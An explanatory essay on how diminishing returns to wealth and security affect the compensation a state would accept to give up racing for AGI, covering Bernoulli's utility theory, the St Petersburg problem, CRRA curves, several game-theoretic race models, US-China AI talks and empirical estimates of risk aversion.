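# Diminishing returns to wealth and security, and the price at which a state would give up an AGI gamble

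## What it means to price a state's AGI gamble

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A state that races to build it takes a gamble, because it might win, it might lose to a rival, or the race might end in a catastrophe that spares nobody. The standard way to value a gamble in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is to find the guaranteed outcome that its holder would accept instead. The price of a state's AGI gamble is therefore the guaranteed outcome it would accept in exchange for not racing.

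The prize could be very large. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) consider machines that far exceed human intelligence and replace almost all human labour, and they find it plausible that growth rates would then rise by several orders of magnitude. They also include much longer lives and, later, the resources of space among the possible gains. A winner might also gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others. But they think the risk of destruction, up to human extinction, would not be very small, and that a race could raise it by giving developers a reason to skimp on safety. They offer these claims as assumptions to reason from, not as a forecast.

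The obvious way to value an AGI gamble is to multiply the prize by the chance of winning it, but this method's weak point is that it treats the thousandth year's income as worth as much to the state as the first. By this method, a state with a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth a thousand years of its present income would want a hundred years' income to stay out, and a prize ten times larger would raise that price tenfold. Without a known upper limit on the prize, the price has no known limit either, so a treaty that offers trade, aid or shared technology looks hopeless.

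### Utility and the certainty equivalent

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli disputed that assumption in a 1738 Latin paper, translated into English as Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying nothing or twenty thousand ducats. The ticket is worth ten thousand under the multiplying rule. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for nine thousand, and that a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Both choices are reasonable because the same sum would affect each man's life differently.

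Bernoulli's rule gives each outcome a number for how much it is worth to the person choosing, averages the numbers weighted by probability, and finds the sure outcome whose number equals that average. In modern terms, a utility function assigns the numbers so that the person prefers gambles with higher averages. The average is the gamble's expected utility. The sure outcome is its certainty equivalent, which the person values exactly as much as the gamble.

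He also argued that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth. Every doubling of wealth then adds the same utility, whether from one ducat to two or from a thousand to two thousand. The logarithm is one example of concave utility, in which each further unit of a good adds less than the one before.

Suppose a state has an even chance of ending up with 100 units of national wealth or with 1. If its utility is linear, so that every unit counts the same, the gamble is worth the average, 50.5. If its utility is logarithmic, the average of log 100 and log 1 is log 10, so the certainty equivalent is 10. (Bernoulli stated his rule as a geometric mean, which gives the same result, since the square root of 100 × 1 is 10.) A state with logarithmic utility would therefore accept about a fifth as much in place of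 the same gamble as a state with linear utility.

The compensation price is the smallest sure benefit that other countries would have to add to what a state has under an agreement to make it as well off as racing. If the agreement leaves the state with 4, the logarithmic state needs 6 more and the linear state needs 46.5 more. If the agreement leaves it with 12, the logarithmic state needs nothing, because it already prefers the agreement to the race. The price therefore depends heavily on what rivals do. Under mutual restraint, where rivals also refrain, a state keeps much of what it has now. A state that stops alone may see a rival win, so it would want much more compensation.

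The History of Economic Thought Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* explains that people with concave utility are averse to risk, those with linear utility are indifferent to it, and those with convex utility, for whom each unit adds more than the last, like it. Someone with convex utility would want more than a gamble's average payoff to give it up. Bernoulli gave the example of a rich prisoner who has two thousand ducats and needs two thousand more to buy his freedom, and so values the second sum more than a poorer free man would. He called such cases exceedingly rare. They may be less rare for states, since a lead just large enough to dominate everyone else works rather like the prisoner's ransom.

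### The St Petersburg problem

Concave utility lowers the price, but it is harder to say whether it makes the price finite when the prize is unlimited. Mathematicians have argued about this since 1713, when Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus raised the question in a letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the modern version. A fair coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips. The chance of winning 2 dollars is a half, 4 dollars a quarter, 8 dollars an eighth, and so on. Each possible outcome adds one dollar to the average payoff, and there are infinitely many outcomes, so the average is infinite. By the multiplying rule, a player should pay any sum to play. Yet the game pays 4 dollars or less three times in four, and hardly anyone would pay much to play it.

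Gabriel Cramér, a mathematician from Geneva, suggested two solutions in a letter of 1728, which Bernoulli printed at the end of his own paper. In Cramér's version the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 ducats and so on. His first suggestion was that money beyond 2^24 ducats, nearly 17 million, makes no difference to a sensible man, which makes the game worth 13 ducats. His second was that satisfaction grows as the square root of money, which makes the game worth about 2.9 ducats. With Bernoulli's logarithm, the game's value depends on the player's wealth. It is worth 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing, about 3 to someone with ten ducats, and about 6 to someone with a thousand.

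Those figures all look reasonable, but they come from two different ideas. Cramér's cap makes utility bounded, meaning that it never exceeds some ceiling, however much of the good there is. The square root and the logarithm are concave but unbounded. Each extra ducat adds less utility than the last, but a large enough fortune will still take total utility past any given level. The difference does not matter for the original coin game.

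The Austrian mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that if utility has no upper bound, one can always find a set of prizes whose expected utility is infinite (summarised in Lengwiler 2008, *The Origins of Expected Utility Theory*). The prizes must grow fast enough to offset the diminishing utility of each additional unit.

Against a logarithm, let the prize after n flips be e to the power 2^n, where e is about 2.718. The first few prizes are roughly 7.4, then 55, then 2,981, then 8.9 million. The natural logarithm of e^(2^n) is just 2^n, and the probability of that prize is 1/2^n, so each possibility contributes

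(1/2^n) × 2^n = 1

to the expected logarithm. The sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + … once more, and it is infinite. One can watch the certainty equivalent run away by cutting the game off after N flips and paying 1 (whose logarithm is zero) if no heads has appeared. The expected logarithm is then N, and the certainty equivalent is e^N. That is about 22,000 for a game of ten flips and 485 million for a game of twenty. For the full game no finite sum is enough, even though half of all players walk away with 7.4.

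The same problem arises with the logarithm and any other utility function that has no ceiling, however concave it is. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the general method for constructing such a gamble in 1951. If utility rises without limit, then for every n there is some amount of money with a utility of 2^n, and that amount can be the nth prize.

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, disputes this conclusion because a player who pays for a ticket might be ruined, and the logarithm falls to minus infinity as wealth goes to zero. In Menger's game, a player with wealth W receives W × e^(2^n) − W if heads first appears on flip n. A logarithmic player should refuse a ticket that costs about 7.4W or more, because at that price heads on the first flip would leave the player with nothing. There is therefore a finite limit on what such a player would pay. Peters is right about buyers, but a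 state that is able to race already holds its gamble, and the question is how much compensation it would need to give the gamble up. Asking for more money does not expose the seller to ruin, so the asking price has no upper limit and Menger's conclusion holds for compensation.

Menger showed only that some gambles have no finite price under unbounded utility, so a real AGI gamble may still have one. If the prize has a definite finite size, the certainty equivalent lies between the worst outcome and the best, whatever the shape of the utility curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection to the coin game from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who said that whoever offers it is a liar, since no bank is indefinitely large. The same objection could apply to AGI, since the matter and energy within a state's reach are presumably finite.

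That reply helps less than it seems to, because a finite prize can still be so large that a state with linear utility would ask for more than the world produces to give up the gamble. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson have also pointed out that if a player with unbounded utility gives even a tiny probability to the bank being able to pay what it promises, the expected utility is infinite again. One can avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities, as the French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 with a threshold of one in ten thousand. This would rule out far-fetched prizes, but not a prize that a government thinks it has a one in three chance of winning.

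### What a ceiling guarantees

Bounded utility gives a more direct reason for the certainty equivalent to be finite, however large the prize. Suppose no outcome has a utility above some ceiling, and at least one outcome with a positive probability lies below it. The gamble's average utility is then strictly below the ceiling. If a sure benefit can bring utility as close to the ceiling as one likes, some finite amount of it is enough to match the gamble.

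An AGI gamble easily meets the condition about outcomes, because losing the race and catastrophe both have some probability and neither is close to the best a state could hope for. The condition about the sure benefit is harder to meet, because money has to be able to bring the state near the same ceiling that victory would. If money cannot buy what the state wants from victory, the guarantee does not apply to an offer of money.

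Some theorists have held that rationality requires a ceiling on utility. Arrow recommended bounded utility because it avoids the St Petersburg problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the requirement to a continuity axiom, under which some chance mixture of the worst and best of three outcomes must be exactly as good as the middle one. An infinitely valuable gamble violates this axiom, since any chance of it, however slim, beats any ordinary prize. But the axiom forces a ceiling only if infinitely valuable gambles are among the options. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gave axioms that allow utility to be unbounded as long as every gamble under consideration has a finite expected utility. A state with unbounded aims is therefore not necessarily irrational, and it takes evidence about a particular government to tell whether its aims have a ceiling.

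Economists usually study the question with a family of curves called constant-relative-risk-aversion (CRRA) utility. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, writes it as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)  when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c  when γ = 1

where c is consumption, ū is a constant and γ (gamma) sets the curvature. At gamma 0 utility is linear, and at gamma 1 it is logarithmic. The name refers to the fact that only proportions matter: if an even chance of 100 or 1 is worth 10, then an even chance of 10,000 or 100 is worth 1,000.

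Gamma also determines whether utility has a ceiling. When gamma is above 1, the exponent 1−γ is negative, so c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. The denominator is also negative, so the whole fraction is negative and approaches zero. Utility therefore rises towards ū but never exceeds it, and as Jones notes, even infinite consumption would bring only finite utility. When gamma is 1 or below, utility has no ceiling.

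The effect on the certainty equivalent is large. The table shows it for the earlier example, an even chance of getting either a prize or 1, as the prize grows.

| Gamma | Ceiling? | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1 million | Prize without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | no | 50.5 | 500,000.5 | no finite value |
| 0.5 | no | 30.3 | 250,500 | no finite value |
| 1 (logarithmic) | no | 10 | 1,000 | no finite value |
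| 1.1 | yes | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 2 | yes | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | yes | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

With gamma at 2, a coin-flip for infinite wealth is worth no more than a sure doubling. With gamma at 1.1 there is a finite answer too, but it is a thousandfold increase, which no treaty partner could supply. The two cases differ in how quickly the state uses up its headroom, meaning the difference between the ceiling and the utility it has now. At gamma 2 each doubling of wealth removes half of the remaining headroom. At gamma 1.1 it takes a 1,024-fold increase to do the same. Saturation, the point beyond which more of a good adds almost nothing to utility, comes early in one case and absurdly late in the other. A ceiling makes the price finite, but a payable price needs a ceiling that is also fairly close. (How large gamma is for national income is an empirical matter.)

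Jones applied these curves to a choice about AI for humanity as a whole. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance each year of ending human existence. He says these figures are made up. A society with logarithmic utility (a gamma of 1) would run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a gamma of 2, it would stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead, neither society would run the AI at all. The result depends on the risk as well as the curve, but at a given yearly risk, raising gamma from 1 to 2 can greatly reduce the total chance of extinction a society would accept.

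CRRA utility also has a defect at low consumption. *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions* (Suen 2009) starts from the fact that the CRRA family as a whole is unbounded. When gamma is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If a catastrophe is modelled as zero consumption, even the slightest chance of it outweighs every bounded prize, so the state would never race and its price would be zero. Jones avoids this by giving death a utility of zero and choosing ū so that life today is worth living. Pricing an AGI gamble likewise requires giving catastrophe its own finite utility.

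No single value of gamma gives utility both a floor and a ceiling. Lengwiler reports Arrow's 1965 result that a utility function bounded at both ends needs relative risk aversion below 1 near zero wealth and above 1 at great wealth. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* sets aside paradoxes that arise only at meaningless levels of wealth, and finds that a constant gamma outside the range 0.75 to 1.15 still implies choices that very few people would make. This range is awkward for pricing because it includes curves with a ceiling and curves without one. It also relies on real-world limits to wealth, which the AGI prize might remove.

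### What it means to give a state a utility function

Bernoulli was thinking of one person's wealth, whereas a state consists of ministries, a legislature, armed forces and a leader, and these often disagree. Ascribing a utility function to a state means claiming that its government's choices under risk are consistent enough for one set of numbers to summarise them. It doesn't require the state to feel satisfaction, but the claim can be false. An election can change the numbers, and a cabinet that votes by majority can prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, in which case no utility function fits its choices.

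The price also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Nicolaus Bernoulli accepted his cousin's theory for a man who values his own prospects, but thought the case was different when a third person, acting as a judge, values them on behalf of others. A government deciding whether to race is in both positions, because it weighs risks for its citizens, most of whom will never see the odds, and also has interests of its own.

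The obvious candidates for what a government wants from AGI are prosperity, security and survival in office. Prosperity means the income and consumption of its people, and it is the objective the CRRA formula fits most naturally. Security means that the state continues to exist and that no other state can attack or dominate it. Survival in office is a goal of the rulers rather than the country, and they may put it ahead of the other two.

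We can't infer from one of these objectives saturating that the others do too. A government might be close to its ceiling in income but far from one in power. The game theorist Robert Aumann made a related point in 1977 about the St Petersburg game, whose prizes he said need not be commodities and could be open-ended pursuits such as research or a religious life. If a government values several objectives and adds up their values, a single objective without a ceiling is enough to make the price infinite again, provided that AGI could deliver that objective without limit.

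## Writing down the gamble: outcomes, odds and what rivals do

Besides victory, defeat and catastrophe, a race for AGI has a fourth possible outcome, in which the rivals share the technology, because they finish close together or because a treaty divides the gains. With all four included, the expected utility of racing is:

value of racing = p(win) × u(win) + p(lose) × u(lose) + p(share) × u(share) + p(catastrophe) × u(catastrophe)

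The price also depends on what the state gets if it refrains, and this matters more than any single entry in the list. If a state refrains while its rival carries on, it can still lose or be destroyed in a catastrophe the rival causes, but it has given up most of its chance of winning. Its price for refraining alone can therefore be very different from its price for refraining together with its rival.

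### Stopping alone and stopping together

The simplest model that shows the difference is in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both also suffer a shared harm c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war. If both choose the same pace, each has a one-half chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x.

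The table gives one country's expected payoff for a low and a high shared cost, using illustrative values of 10 for A, 2 for B and a quarter for x.

| Shared cost | This country's choice | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | baseline | 6 | 3 |
| c = 1 | accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| c = 3 | baseline | 6 | 1 |
| c = 3 | accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When the shared cost is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 5 each when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the shared cost is 3, each country does best by matching its rival. That makes it a coordination game, in which holding back together and accelerating together are both stable. In general, racing dominates when

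(½ − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra prize a country can expect from accelerating while its rival does not.

The same algebra gives the price of holding back, which depends on what the rival does. If the rival accelerates, the price is (½ − x)(A − B), which is 2 whether the shared cost c is low or high. The cost drops out because the rival's acceleration causes it either way. If the rival holds back, the price is (½ − x)(A − B) − c, which is 1 when c is low and −1 when c is high. A large enough shared cost therefore means that a country gives up nothing by holding back alongside its rival.

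Even the price of joint restraint depends on what the state would otherwise be doing. With the low shared cost, a country prefers an agreement (6) to a race without one (5), so it would pay up to 1 for the agreement. Once the agreement is in force, the country could gain 1 by cheating. Either compensation or inspections would remove that temptation. If the rival is sure to notice cheating and accelerate in response, the cheater can expect something closer to 5 than to 7. Abraham and colleagues likewise think that cooperation will need ways for each side to verify the other's actions.

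They also let the game repeat. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and then both countries collect the ordinary returns on that round's AI work. For countries that commit to one pace until AGI arrives, holding back together is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((½ − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

where C is the interim return when both hold back and F is the return to a country that accelerates alone. With the numbers above and a low shared cost, the middle bracket is 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint needs an advantage of about 0.11 per round. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs an advantage of 1. A buyer could supply that advantage in yearly instalments, but would have to raise them steeply once governments came to think that AGI was near.

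### A rival who will not stop

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at a later moment, when the race is under way and each state must decide whether to deploy an AGI. The model draws on real-options theory, which treats an irreversible investment as something an investor may make at any time and often does better to postpone. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of ruin to each state, I the cost of deploying and S the follower's share of the prize. The payoffs are:

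leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The ruin term is the same on both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D. If the state instead compares leading with nobody deploying, where its payoff is zero, the ruin term remains, and leading is worthwhile only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, because a state there deploys to forestall its rival even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody deployed.

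Suppose π is 0.8, S is 0, I is 1 and D is 100. A state will deploy to beat its rival once V passes 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 26.25. Doubling D, the cost of ruin, raises the second threshold to 51.25 and leaves the first unchanged. If V is 10, leading is worth −13 and following is worth −20, so the state would need to be paid at least 7 to stop alone, and would itself pay up to 13 for a world in which nobody deploys. A larger catastrophe widens the gap between these two prices by raising the value of everyone stopping.

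Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to change them directly. One is for the leader to post a bond that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Fully correcting the incentive would take a bond of 2D, which Tan concedes nobody could post. The other is to share the prize. With the same numbers, promising the follower about 49 percent would be enough to remove the suicide region, so sharing can serve as part of the compensation.

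Beliefs about safety can further raise the price of stopping alone. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the advantage of leading grows by D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. With D at 100, a difference of ten percentage points adds 10 to the state's price. A government that fears catastrophe more can therefore demand a higher price for stopping, provided it also thinks its rival's AGI would be less safe than its own.

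Apart from that last complication, the danger has no effect on the price of stopping alone in either model. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) get a different result in their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. They set the payoff of a safe win at 1 and of a safe loss at 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If control is lost, both states lose C, which may be greater than 1. A state that races and wins loses control 15 percent of the time, while a state that pauses and still wins never does.

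The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the two states and on σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. When σ is low, even a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. For evenly matched states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. By the model's formulas, pausing is then the better choice once C exceeds about 1.6 if the rival also pauses, or about 8.9 if the rival races.

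That last figure is finite because the state that pauses keeps an 18 percent chance of finishing first, and if it does, nobody loses control. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country's haste brings the full shared loss whoever finishes first. In Tan's model, the follower never deploys. The models therefore differ on whether a careful state could still win, and whether its win would make a careless rival harmless. Roussel and colleagues admit that the loser might still build its own system, which would weaken their case for pausing alone.

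Their thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". If the states are equally matched, with the settings above, a C below 1.6 gives Preemption, where both race. A C between 1.6 and 8.9 gives Trust, where each pauses if it expects the other to, and a C above 8.9 gives Safe Harmony, where each pauses regardless. The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead. If the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time at equal pace, Subversion covers values of C from about 1.4 to 3.6. The frontrunner then pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races even if the frontrunner pauses, so only the laggard would need compensation.

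Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or if the technology is more uncertain. For equals, lowering W to 0.7 brings them down to about 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 brings them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues think the real world is moving towards a moratorium because governments and the public see the harm from losing control as growing. They point to the open letters of 2023, to polls in which most Americans say that AI poses risks to humanity, and to the safety institutes that several governments have founded. These are decent evidence of growing concern but much weaker evidence about C, which measures the harm relative to the prize, because the advances that alarm people can also make the prize look bigger. The 15 percent risk is also a matter of opinion, since it comes from surveys of AI researchers.

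In both this model and RAND's, restraint still leads to advanced AI. Here, two evenly matched states that pause each have an even chance of a safe win, and RAND's baseline countries just go more slowly. The models can therefore be used to estimate only what a state would want in return for racing carefully instead of carelessly. A state that gave up AGI altogether would also give up the careful gamble, so it would want more.

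### How much trust restraint needs

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. They start from the beliefs of those who advocate racing, who think that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that if those beliefs are true, racing is also extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to overpower other great powers could also overpower its owner if its owner lost control. And whoever controlled it inside the country could overturn the constitution. They conclude that each of two rival states would prefer that neither build superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to.

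Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They therefore say that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the result depends on the payoff for racing alone, which an advocate of racing would dispute. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only if it thought there was more than a one-in-two chance that its rival would.

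Their paper also has an example in which a survival-minded state races. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination no better than extinction. It builds, because 10 percent is less than 20. Money doesn't affect the decision because the United States cares only about survival. But it would stop without payment if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent, since China's restraint would be enough compensation.

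### What the loser loses

All these models need a value for losing, and much of the case for racing assumes that losing would be terrible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a state that wins the race could dominate the others. Very advanced AI might let a state overwhelm a country with today's AI but give it little advantage over one that is six months behind. Domination may therefore require a large lead, and large leads are hard to keep. A follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs, or sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. It can also steal the leader's model, since leading companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could create a large lead, but they think it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then it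 couldn't use that AI to dominate other states.

The political scientist James Fearon goes further on the military question in an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that AGI will give no state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, nor a perfect defence against one. Such an operation would be immensely complex, nobody could test it realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around or find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that loses the race keeps its independence even against a much richer winner. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. The price of giving up the gamble also depends on those beliefs, so Fearon's argument lowers the price only for governments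 that accept his argument.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their conclusions in payoff tables, starting from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They cut mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and racing alone to 3 because of the doubts about domination. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, so racing no longer dominates. They warn readers to attach little weight to the numbers beyond their order, but the order itself depends on the size of the second cut, which their argument does not establish. Cutting racing alone to 3.1 would have left the prisoner's dilemma in place.

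They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to. If so, a state would lose less by stopping alone than it would in the other models, which hold the rival's choice fixed. They don't estimate how much a rival would respond, and the price at which a state would give up the gamble depends on that.

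### Putting the payoffs on a curve

The models differ in what their payoffs measure, and this decides whether one can read a price from them.

| Model | What the payoffs measure | Linear in the prize? |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Value of coming first or second, less a shared cost | Yes |
| Tan | Value of AGI in money, less the costs of ruin and deployment | Yes, and the states are risk-neutral |
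| Roussel and colleagues | Utility, with a safe win set at 1 | Linear in the scaled payoffs; the prize's size is hidden in C and W |
| Katzke and Futerman | Survival, with illustrative numbers from 0 to 10 | No, since a larger prize adds nothing |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | The order of the outcomes only | The numbers are too loose to tell |

Setting the value of a win, W, at 1 hides whether a state's utility saturates. With W at 1, C is how much worse catastrophe is than total defeat, divided by how much better victory is than total defeat. If the prize becomes ten times larger, C falls to about a tenth for a state with linear utility, so a state that started at 5, in the Trust world, drops to 0.5 and into Preemption. For a state whose utility has a ceiling, there is a limit to how much better victory can be than defeat, so C can't fall below some floor, however large the prize.

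The RAND condition shows the effect of curvature more directly. With the prizes passed through a utility function, racing dominates when

(½ − x)(u(A) − u(B)) > c

where c is now a loss of utility. Measure outcomes as multiples of a country's present income, and let x be a quarter. Let B be 2, on the assumption that AGI spreads and makes the loser richer as well. Let c be as bad as losing a fifth of present income. The table shows the left side of the condition for three of the CRRA curves described earlier. Each curve has its own units, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

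| Prize A | Linear | Logarithmic | Gamma of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 24.5 | 0.98 | 0.123 |
| 1,000 | 249.5 | 1.55 | 0.125 |
| without limit | no limit | no limit | 0.125 |
| *Shared cost c* | *0.20* | *0.22* | *0.25* |

Racing is the dominant strategy for a country with linear utility once the prize exceeds 2.8 times its present income, and for one with logarithmic utility once the prize exceeds 4.9 times. It is never dominant for a country with a gamma of 2, because the most utility the country can gain by accelerating is half of what it loses from the shared danger. The prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes a coordination game and remains one however large the prize is.

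The linear column overstates the incentive to pursue the prize because c is fixed, which means a catastrophe harms the winner no more than the loser. In a catastrophe that destroys everything, the winner would lose its whole prize. (Abraham and colleagues list the missing link between costs and rewards among their model's limitations.) If the model included this loss, even a country with linear utility facing an unlimited prize would keep to mutual restraint if accelerating carried more than a one-in-three chance of such a catastrophe.

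The more serious problem is the assumption that the loser ends up richer. Suppose instead that losing halves a country's income, so that B is ½. The country with a gamma of 2 now finds that racing dominates for any prize above its present income, while the linear country still needs a prize of 1.3 times its income. Diminishing returns make a huge prize less tempting, but they also make a loss more frightening. Curvature lowers the price of restraint only if the state can live with losing, which is why the arguments about domination matter so much. (Whether security itself saturates is a separate question.)

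A ceiling on utility also changes Tan's result. Suppose we multiply the most utility that victory can add by the chance that the AGI is safe. If the product is less than the expected loss from ruin plus the cost of deploying, no prize is large enough to make deployment better than nobody deploying, so the suicide region has no upper edge. Each state would still want payment to stop alone, but both would gain from stopping together, whatever the prize.

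### Whether restraint together is on offer

The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have started to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the new dialogue in September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text calls the talks an AI dialogue. Both governments' statements, which appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, with a further exchange due in November. They also add a bilateral channel for reporting AI incidents.

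The most recent account is The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covers a speech US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on 10 November. He said a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. He also said they would keep competing. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

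As of 10 November 2026, neither government had publicly offered to pause or slow its AI development in exchange for the other doing the same. A shared testing method or a hotline could slightly raise each side's confidence in the other, which would help somewhat if the race is a trust dilemma. But a state that stopped today would stop alone, at the higher price. The two governments do have a forum for trading economic benefits, a new Board of Trade that is to settle mutual tariff cuts on 30 billion dollars of goods in each direction. However, Bessent presented the cuts as a trade measure, separate from the AI talks.

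## Prosperity: how fast extra national income loses value

Prosperity is the part of the AGI prize that other countries could most easily match, since trade, aid and shared technology all raise national income. Whether they could afford to match it depends on gamma (γ), the curvature parameter in CRRA utility. If one country is twice as rich per person as another, an extra dollar is worth 2^(−γ) times as much to the richer one. That is 50 percent as much when γ is 1, 38 percent when it is 1.4, and 25 percent when it is 2.

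### The values governments use

Governments need a gamma whenever they compare costs and benefits that fall on people with different incomes, or on people in different decades. The UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, the Green Book, sets gamma at 1 (in its 2022 edition) for discounting the future:

discount rate = 1.5% for impatience and unforeseen risks + γ × 2% growth = 3.5%

Gamma enters the formula because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will be worth less to them. The same guide uses a gamma of 1.3 to weigh gains to poor households against gains to rich ones today.

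The American equivalent is Circular A-4, in which the White House budget office tells agencies how to analyse regulations. Its November 2023 revision let agencies give more weight to gains for poorer people, using a gamma of 1.4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which has no gamma. Agencies following the 2003 version add up dollars regardless of who receives them and describe the distribution separately. That amounts to a gamma of 0 between people, but we can infer very little from it about how the United States would treat a gamble with its whole national income, because the budget office didn't write the circular with such a gamble in mind.

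### Where the estimates come from

One method infers gamma from income tax. Suppose a government sets its tax rates so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of utility. Then

γ = log(1 − marginal rate) / log(1 − average rate)

If governments set income taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility, then a tax rate of 25 percent on a person's whole income and 35 percent on their last dollar implies a gamma of 1.5. Evans (2005), in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Consumption*, applied this method to 20 rich countries and found an average of about 1.4. The assumption of equal sacrifice is the weak point, because tax rates also reflect elections, lobbying and fear of driving away high earners.

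Gamma can also be estimated from how saving responds to interest rates. Higher rates give people a reason to spend less now and more later, but people with a higher gamma are less willing to let their consumption vary between years. If a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate makes consumption grow half a point faster, gamma is 2. Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 169 such studies and corrected for researchers' habit of reporting only the results that look sensible. For people who own financial assets, his corrected figures imply a gamma of roughly 2.5 to 3.3.

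Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated a gamma of 1.26 from how quickly reported happiness levels off as income rises, using surveys from more than 50 countries. The Green Book's 1.3 is based on their work. But the surveys' happiness scales have a top score, which may cause some of the levelling off.

Economists who specialise in discounting don't agree on gamma either. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed about 200 of them. Their answers ranged from 0 to 5, with a median of 1 and a mean of 1.35.

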